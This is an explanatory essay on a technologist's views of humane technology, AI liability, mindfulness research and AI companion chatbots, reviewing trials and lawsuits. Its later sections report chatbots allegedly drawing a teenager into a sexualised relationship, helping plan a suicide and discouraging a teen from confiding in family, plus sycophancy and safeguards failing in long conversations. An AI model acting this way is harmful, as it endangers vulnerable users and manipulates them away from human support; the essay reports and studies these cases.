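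The principles can also conflict. For example, the user might ask the agent for help eating less fast food, then order a burger at midnight a month later. The third principle supports a reminder, because the user has a considered aim. But a reminder at a weak moment is also psychological pressure, and under CHT's sixth principle, technology should not override human weaknesses. CHT does not rank the principles. It offers them as a way to understand why some interventions work better than others, rather than as a set of rules.

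General principles can still be useful if people check real products against them. In *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026), evaluators inspected nine deployed AI agents to find where each followed or violated 14 principles. The results varied by agent, domain and stage of interaction. CHT says it evaluates the psychological and social effects of AI products, so it could check products against its own seven principles in a similar way. This would answer the complaint that the principles are too vague for a product to violate, but it would not show which principle should take priority when two conflict.

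### Concentrated or widely shared AI

The stakes are much higher when the conflict is about who should have powerful AI. Fernando told Awakin that both extremes are dangerous. If a few companies control the technology, outsiders cannot see what they are doing, and the companies may come to control their own regulators. If everyone has it, malicious people get a large advantage over defenders. He treats this as a question of matching power with responsibility. But in its version of that principle, CHT calls for both broad access and protection against catastrophic misuse, without saying how much of one to give up for the other.

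Fernando's most useful contribution on conflicts is the head start for defenders that he praised in the case of Mythos Preview, because it lets society have both conflicting goods, one after the other. But someone has to choose the defenders, and a company that does so becomes even more powerful. The approach also assumes that a head start is enough. That holds for a flaw that engineers can patch in a few weeks, but not for convincing fake video, because no patch would prepare the public for it.

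### How humane products could win

Near the end of the June episode, Fernando gave advice to technologists and funders who have invested in humane products and must compete with companies that haven't. He said they can lobby for laws that require what they already do, and pay for research that measures harms and the benefits of alternatives. They can set industry standards based on practices their competitors also accept. They can also support lawsuits and whistleblowers, and run campaigns that teach customers to demand safer products.

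These are all ways to change what competition rewards. A company that already tests its models for six months has a selfish reason to want a law that makes its rivals do the same. A large company could also use such a law to impose costs that small rivals can't afford, which is a form of the regulatory capture Fernando warns about.

Fernando uses car safety as his model. Carmakers at first had little interest in spending money on it. Then public pressure made traffic deaths unacceptable, and carmakers, insurers and regulators worked out rewards and penalties. Governments added licensing offices and traffic codes and updated them as cars changed. He calls the task for AI a harder version of this.

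The comparison shows that an industry can become much safer without disappearing. But Congress did not pass the first major national law on vehicle safety until 1966, 58 years after Ford began selling the Model T, and Fernando believes AI will do its damage far faster than that. Unlike car crashes, the gradual loss of a shared sense of what is true leaves no victims whom officials can count. And once thousands of people have downloaded an AI model, no one can recall it the way a manufacturer recalls a faulty car.

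### The AI Roadmap and the bills

In 2026, the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) published a broader program, *The AI Roadmap*, which also has seven principles, but different ones. It calls for safe and transparent development, a duty of care to the public, design for well-being, protection of meaningful work, protection of rights, international limits on AI, and a balance of power in society. Work, rights and international limits are mostly beyond a product designer's reach, so this list is aimed more at governments and voters. Another CHT report, *Preserving What Makes Us Human*, adds five "core mandates". Having three overlapping lists makes it harder to tell which commitments matter most to CHT.

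Camille Carlton and Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology's policy team explained the program in the center's spring 2026 podcast episode *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*. They want changes in norms, laws and design to reinforce one another. They stress the norm that AI is a product, so its maker should be responsible for defects, as a carmaker is. AI companies have argued in court that a chatbot's output is speech, which could exempt it from product liability law.

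The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would define AI as a product in federal law. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect AI whistleblowers nationwide. Both were still proposals when Furlong described them that spring. He reported more progress in the states, where New York, California and Colorado had passed laws on some aspects of safety, transparency and whistleblowing. Josh Lash of CHT's podcast team added that California, Oregon and Utah were considering design standards for chatbots. In 2025 the industry had backed a moratorium that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Furlong wants both state and federal rules because states act faster but only Congress can protect everyone.

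### How far liability should go

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Suppose that releasing a model earns its maker $10 million but, even after every reasonable precaution, does $12 million of harm to other people. Under a negligence rule, the careful maker owes nothing, so it releases the model and society loses a net $2 million. Under strict liability, the maker would lose that $2 million itself, so it would not release the model.

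Suppose that users also get $5 million of benefit that the maker cannot charge for. Release would leave society $3 million better off, but under strict liability the maker would still lose $2 million, so it would hold the model back. The main economic argument against strict liability is that makers would pay for all of the harm but collect only part of the benefit. There are also practical objections. The maker of a general-purpose model can't foresee every use, users may be less careful if someone else will pay, and small companies may be unable to afford the insurance.

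How much this matters to CHT depends on who is speaking. Raskin suggested in June that whoever trains a model should become responsible for anything people do with it, which is about as strict as liability can be. Fernando called liability "really powerful" without specifying a standard. But the Roadmap refers to foreseeable harm, and Furlong to reasonable steps to reduce risk, which is closer to the language of negligence. That milder standard avoids most of the objections, but it would let a careful company release the model in the first example.

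A reasonable compromise is to reserve strict liability for the most dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into critical networks, which could do enormous harm to outsiders. American courts have long applied strict liability to blasting with explosives. Even then, a very large disaster could cost more than the company is worth, so lawmakers would also have to require insurance or safety tests before release.

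Neither rule would do much about the loss of shared understanding, which Fernando says appears on no company's balance sheet. A court could make a company pay for this loss only if someone proved how much a particular product had harmed them, and the loss is spread thinly over everyone. To address it, he has to rely on standards, regulation and public pressure.

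## Attention, mindfulness and chatbots as companions

Laws and lawsuits take years, and people use the products in the meantime. Fernando's advice to them comes from Buddhist practice and starts with attention. He told Lion's Roar that attention is the most valuable currency people have, because they need it to guide their intentions and behavior. Someone who picks up a phone to call a parent and then watches videos for half an hour still means to call, but their attention has gone to the videos. On the Mind & Life Podcast in 2022, he extended the point to societies, saying they cannot solve problems such as climate change if their members cannot concentrate on them.

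### How products train their users

Fernando thinks every product trains the person who uses it. Meditators train their attention on purpose, and by the same logic, he says, someone who watches one 15-second video after another gets used to short bursts and finds the next slow task harder. Products can also train values. Children learn from likes, comments and shares which behavior gets attention, much as toddlers learn how gravity works. Fernando calls this "social physics".

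He therefore suggests judging a product by what stays with you after you stop using it and by whether you can do without it. He applies the second test even to guided meditations. If people cannot meditate without an app, he says, the app is probably harming them.

The second test is too strict, because people who can't read without glasses are not worse off for owning them. It works better for abilities that people could develop themselves and might lose by relying on a product, such as staying calm or talking to strangers.

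Experimental evidence supports the idea that using social media makes people use it more later. *Digital Addiction* (2022), by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, reports an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. The economists paid some of them to spend less time on social media, and these people kept using it less after the payments stopped. Others were able to set limits on their future screen time and also cut down, which suggests that they had been using their phones more than they wanted to. The economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

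### Why meditators need renunciation

Fernando doubts that experienced meditators resist these products better than other people. A serious meditator may practice for 45 minutes a day, while the phone is nearby for eight hours or more. Companies have also tested their designs on enormous numbers of people and found weaknesses that everyone shares. He says that many experienced teachers have had trouble with their own devices and have taken drastic steps to get away from them.

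His answer is renunciation, which here means deciding in advance to stay away from something. "Win it by not being in the fight," he said in his conversation with Hübl. In practice this means keeping the phone at a distance, turning off notifications and setting limits like those parents set for a child. Mindfulness has a smaller role. It helps people notice whether an experience feels pleasant or unpleasant before they react, which gives them a moment to choose.

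The 2022 experiment supports the advice about limits. It fits less well with Fernando's description of a supercomputer that almost nobody can resist, because the economists estimate that more than two-thirds of social media use is not caused by weak self-control.

### Mindfulness in schools

Fernando also helped test whether children benefit from mindfulness lessons. While he ran Mindful Schools, he and the researcher David Black studied its five-week program at a public elementary school in Richmond, California, where 83% of the pupils received free lunches. The children did short exercises, such as following their breath or eating a raisin slowly. Seventeen teachers rated 409 pupils on attention, self-control, participation and respect for others. According to Blueprints' *Mindful Schools*, a review by a registry that grades prevention programs, the ratings rose by a quarter to a half of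 a standard deviation, a measure of how much the pupils differed from one another. The improvement remained seven weeks later.

The study cannot show that the program caused the improvement in behavior, because every child received some training. Black and Fernando, who acknowledged this limit, randomly assigned classrooms to either the program alone or the program plus seven weekly sessions. Children may settle down during a school term anyway, and the teachers, who knew about the program and joined in the exercises, may have expected to see better behavior. The school had also asked for the program. The design could test whether the extra sessions helped, and mostly they did not, although attention kept improving only in the classrooms that had them.

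Blueprints rates the evidence for the program as insufficient. The review also covers a better-designed 2018 study, in which Viglas and Perlman compared Toronto kindergarten classrooms with and without the program. Assistants tested the self-regulation of 127 children without knowing which of them had taken part, and the children who had taken part did better.

MYRIAD, a British trial of a different program, was about 20 times the size of the Richmond study. It randomly assigned 85 secondary schools with 8,376 pupils either to teach ten mindfulness lessons or to continue their usual social and emotional teaching. *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training* (Kuyken, Ball and colleagues, 2022) reports that after a year, the two groups differed by no more than 0.02 standard deviations in risk of depression, social and emotional difficulties, or well-being.

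In November 2026, Jones, Ball and colleagues published a roughly two-year follow-up, *Longer term impact of universal school-based mindfulness training*, which again found little advantage for pupils. In the larger of two cohorts, pupils who had taken the lessons scored one point higher on a well-being scale that runs from 14 to 70. However, the researchers followed up only 42% of that cohort, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when they used only complete data. Teachers in the same cohort reported slightly less stress and a better school climate.

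MYRIAD is good evidence that these lessons are no better for 11- to 14-year-olds than what British schools already teach. It is weaker evidence about people who actually meditate, because between 70% and 90% of the pupils practiced outside class three times at most. The Richmond children were younger and took a different course, so the two results don't contradict each other. But MYRIAD should count for much more when a school decides whether to buy a mindfulness program, because it had the comparison group that Richmond lacked.

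Fernando could reply that he had predicted this. In 2022 he called it "a very unfair fight" to give children mindfulness lessons and then hand their minds over to devices. He said that American teenage boys spent more than ten hours a day on screens for entertainment and girls nine. These figures are somewhat too high, since the survey he cited put the average for all teenagers at eight hours and 39 minutes. Still, the whole MYRIAD course, with ten lessons of 30 to 50 minutes each, took less time than that daily average. That makes his explanation plausible, but the trial did not test it, because the researchers did not vary pupils' phone use.

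### Is mindfulness a private answer to a social problem?

Critics of the mindfulness industry object that it teaches people to adjust to bad conditions instead of changing them. Fernando largely agrees. He said in 2022 that he and his colleagues had always worried about "enabling of a broken system", for example by relieving teachers' stress without changing what causes it. The MYRIAD results fit that worry well, since the teachers benefited more clearly than the children. Fernando still thinks the training is worthwhile, because teachers told Mindful Schools that they found it valuable.

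He makes a similar criticism of his own tradition, telling Lion's Roar that Buddhists, especially in the Theravada school he knows best, can be too focused on the individual, while technology trains whole societies at once. A person who meditates every day still lives among people who get their news from divisive feeds.

His advice about renunciation has the same weakness. A teenager who quits social media alone may lose touch with friends, but loses much less if those friends quit too. Fernando described something like this when he said *The Social Dilemma* had made it easier for young people to leave the platforms, because they no longer looked like outcasts. Renunciation can therefore be a collective remedy, but only if people organize it, as a school or a group of parents can.

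### The argument from friction

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by the advocacy group Common Sense Media that 52% of American teenagers talk to AI companions at least a few times a month.

In his Lion's Roar interview, Fernando asked listeners to imagine a chatbot that protects children's privacy, avoids harmful stereotypes, and is thoughtful and compassionate. He thinks it could still harm children. Other people have bad days and troubles of their own, and children learn to deal with this by spending time with them. A child who mostly talks to a chatbot that is always friendly gets less practice and will suffer for it later. "Some friction is very important," he said, comparing it to a meditation retreat, where people have to learn to put up with discomfort.

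Unlike most of his criticism of AI, this argument does not depend on incentives. A charity with no interest in engagement could build such a chatbot, and the child would still miss the same lessons. Incentives affect only whether the developer tries to prevent this, because a company that profits from long conversations has little reason to send a child away to play.

The argument is weak in assuming that chatbots replace other people. Children have always had easy company in pets, books and imaginary friends, and most learn to get along with difficult people anyway. A shy child might even rehearse a hard conversation with a chatbot before having it with a person. The argument is strongest for a child who turns to the chatbot after every quarrel instead of making up with a friend.

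### Fernando's case for chatbots

In the same interview, Fernando also supported some use of chatbots in mental health care. He said that hundreds of millions of people with mental health problems have no access to a therapist, and that many who do cannot afford sessions often enough to make progress. He objected to the quick reply that only humans should do this work, because many people have no human to turn to. He proposed a tiered system in which carefully trained chatbots would answer basic questions and refer harder ones to people. For meditation, experienced teachers could test and approve the chatbots. He had tried GPT-4 with some teachers he knew, and thought it did "a pretty good job".

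By August 2026 Fernando was more impressed by the models and more specific about the risks. He told Awakin that meditation students are "starved for expertise", since even on a retreat they get very little time with a teacher, and that newer models comment quite well on a person's practice. But a chatbot will also go along with a grudge. If someone is depressed, angry or narcissistic, he said, "it won't regulate you in the way a human would". He advised people to keep chats short, give the chatbot a narrow task, and check in occasionally with a good teacher. He thinks over its suggestions and discusses them with his wife and parents.

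Some evidence supports the advice about length. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature by its technology commission, cites research suggesting that long conversations make delusional spirals more likely and can cause a chatbot's safeguards to fail. It also describes a 2026 study of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had seriously harmed them. When one of them mentioned suicidal thoughts, the chatbot argued against self-harm only 56.4% of the time. The researchers chose people who already reported harm, so the figure does not describe ordinary use, but it illustrates what Fernando means by going off the rails.

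Fernando's warning about children is compatible with his case for access because the alternatives to a chatbot differ in the two cases. Knox and colleagues define harm by comparing how a companion's users fare with how they would fare without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. Fernando's imaginary chatbot is already well designed, so only the first comparison matters. Without it, a child might be playing with other children, while an adult on a long waiting list might have nobody to talk to.

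### What the chatbot trials found

The best evidence for the second case comes from Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College trained to give therapy. In a 2025 trial in *NEJM AI*, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest were put on a waiting list. Among the users, symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average, symptoms of anxiety by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%. The users improved significantly more than the people on the waiting list.

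A waiting list is a fair comparison for people who would otherwise get no help, the group Fernando has in mind, but it cannot separate the effect of the therapy from the encouragement of receiving any treatment. Clinical staff also monitored the conversations and could step in, so the trial supports his supervised tiers much better than it supports confiding in an ordinary chatbot. It is unclear how long such benefits last. JCOTS cites other research on therapy chatbots in which the improvement was clear after two months and negligible after three.

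The trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab was larger and tested ordinary ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

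On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also spent slightly less time with other people. Neither change is good evidence of the chatbot's effect, because every group used it and the season alone could explain both. People who used it more each day ended lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than lighter users who started at the same level. This looks like the displacement that Fernando fears, but participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness could have led to heavier use. For example, someone who goes through a breakup halfway through the month may become lonelier and then chat more.

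One result goes against a simple version of his view. People used the engaging voice longest, at 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, yet they were less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text users who spent the same amount of time with it. This advantage faded with heavy use. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the voice affected how long people talked, so adjusting for time partly undoes the randomization.

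A smaller trial did have a group without a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano, in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), assigned people to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes the results. Among 183 participants, 21 days of daily chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks after the study the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. The trial was short, but the result is evidence against the idea that companions are addictive for everyone.

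The evidence closest to Fernando's argument comes from an experiment with 3,000 people, which JCOTS also describes. Participants who received uncritical agreement from a chatbot found that later interactions with humans took more effort, and they were less satisfied with their social lives. Fernando proposed this mechanism, and here the researchers controlled who got the flattering chatbot. But they tested sycophancy, which a well-made companion would avoid, and a chatbot that sometimes disagreed with its user might not have the same effect. Evidence on longer use is starting to appear. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being because people have less contact with other humans, though this association does not show which came first.

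None of these trials shows what happens to children as they grow up with a companion chatbot. JCOTS concluded in August 2026 that the scientific evidence on minors is limited. In tests it cites, general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately to adolescents' mental health emergencies more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots. This is a good reason to keep teenagers away from today's companion apps, but the friction argument is about products without such faults. To test that argument, researchers would have to follow children for years, recording what the chatbot replaced and how well the children handle conflict. Until someone does, Fernando's claim about children is a reasonable worry without direct evidence.

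### The lawsuits over Character.AI and ChatGPT

The court cases are about chatbots that allegedly behaved badly, so they would not settle that question either. CHT has taken part in them as an organization, but there is no record that Fernando worked on them.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship. CHT gave her lawyers technical and policy advice. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped their son plan his suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family. CHT also advised on that case. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and bypassed its safeguards.

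Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case, arguing that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive what a chatbot writes, even though a chatbot has no rights of its own. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to treat the output as protected speech at that stage. She let the product liability claims go ahead where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

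This ruling was important for CHT, which wants the law to treat AI as a product. But it was a preliminary decision by one trial judge, who had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Character Technologies and its co-defendant, Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to her son's death, and no higher court ruled on the free-speech defense.

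More cases against OpenAI have followed. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the suits accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Two days later, the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. By December 1 there were 33 coordinated cases against the company, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

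These remain allegations. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that the families are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible. They will have to persuade a court that ChatGPT's design was defective and helped cause the harm, which is difficult when someone was in distress before the conversations began.
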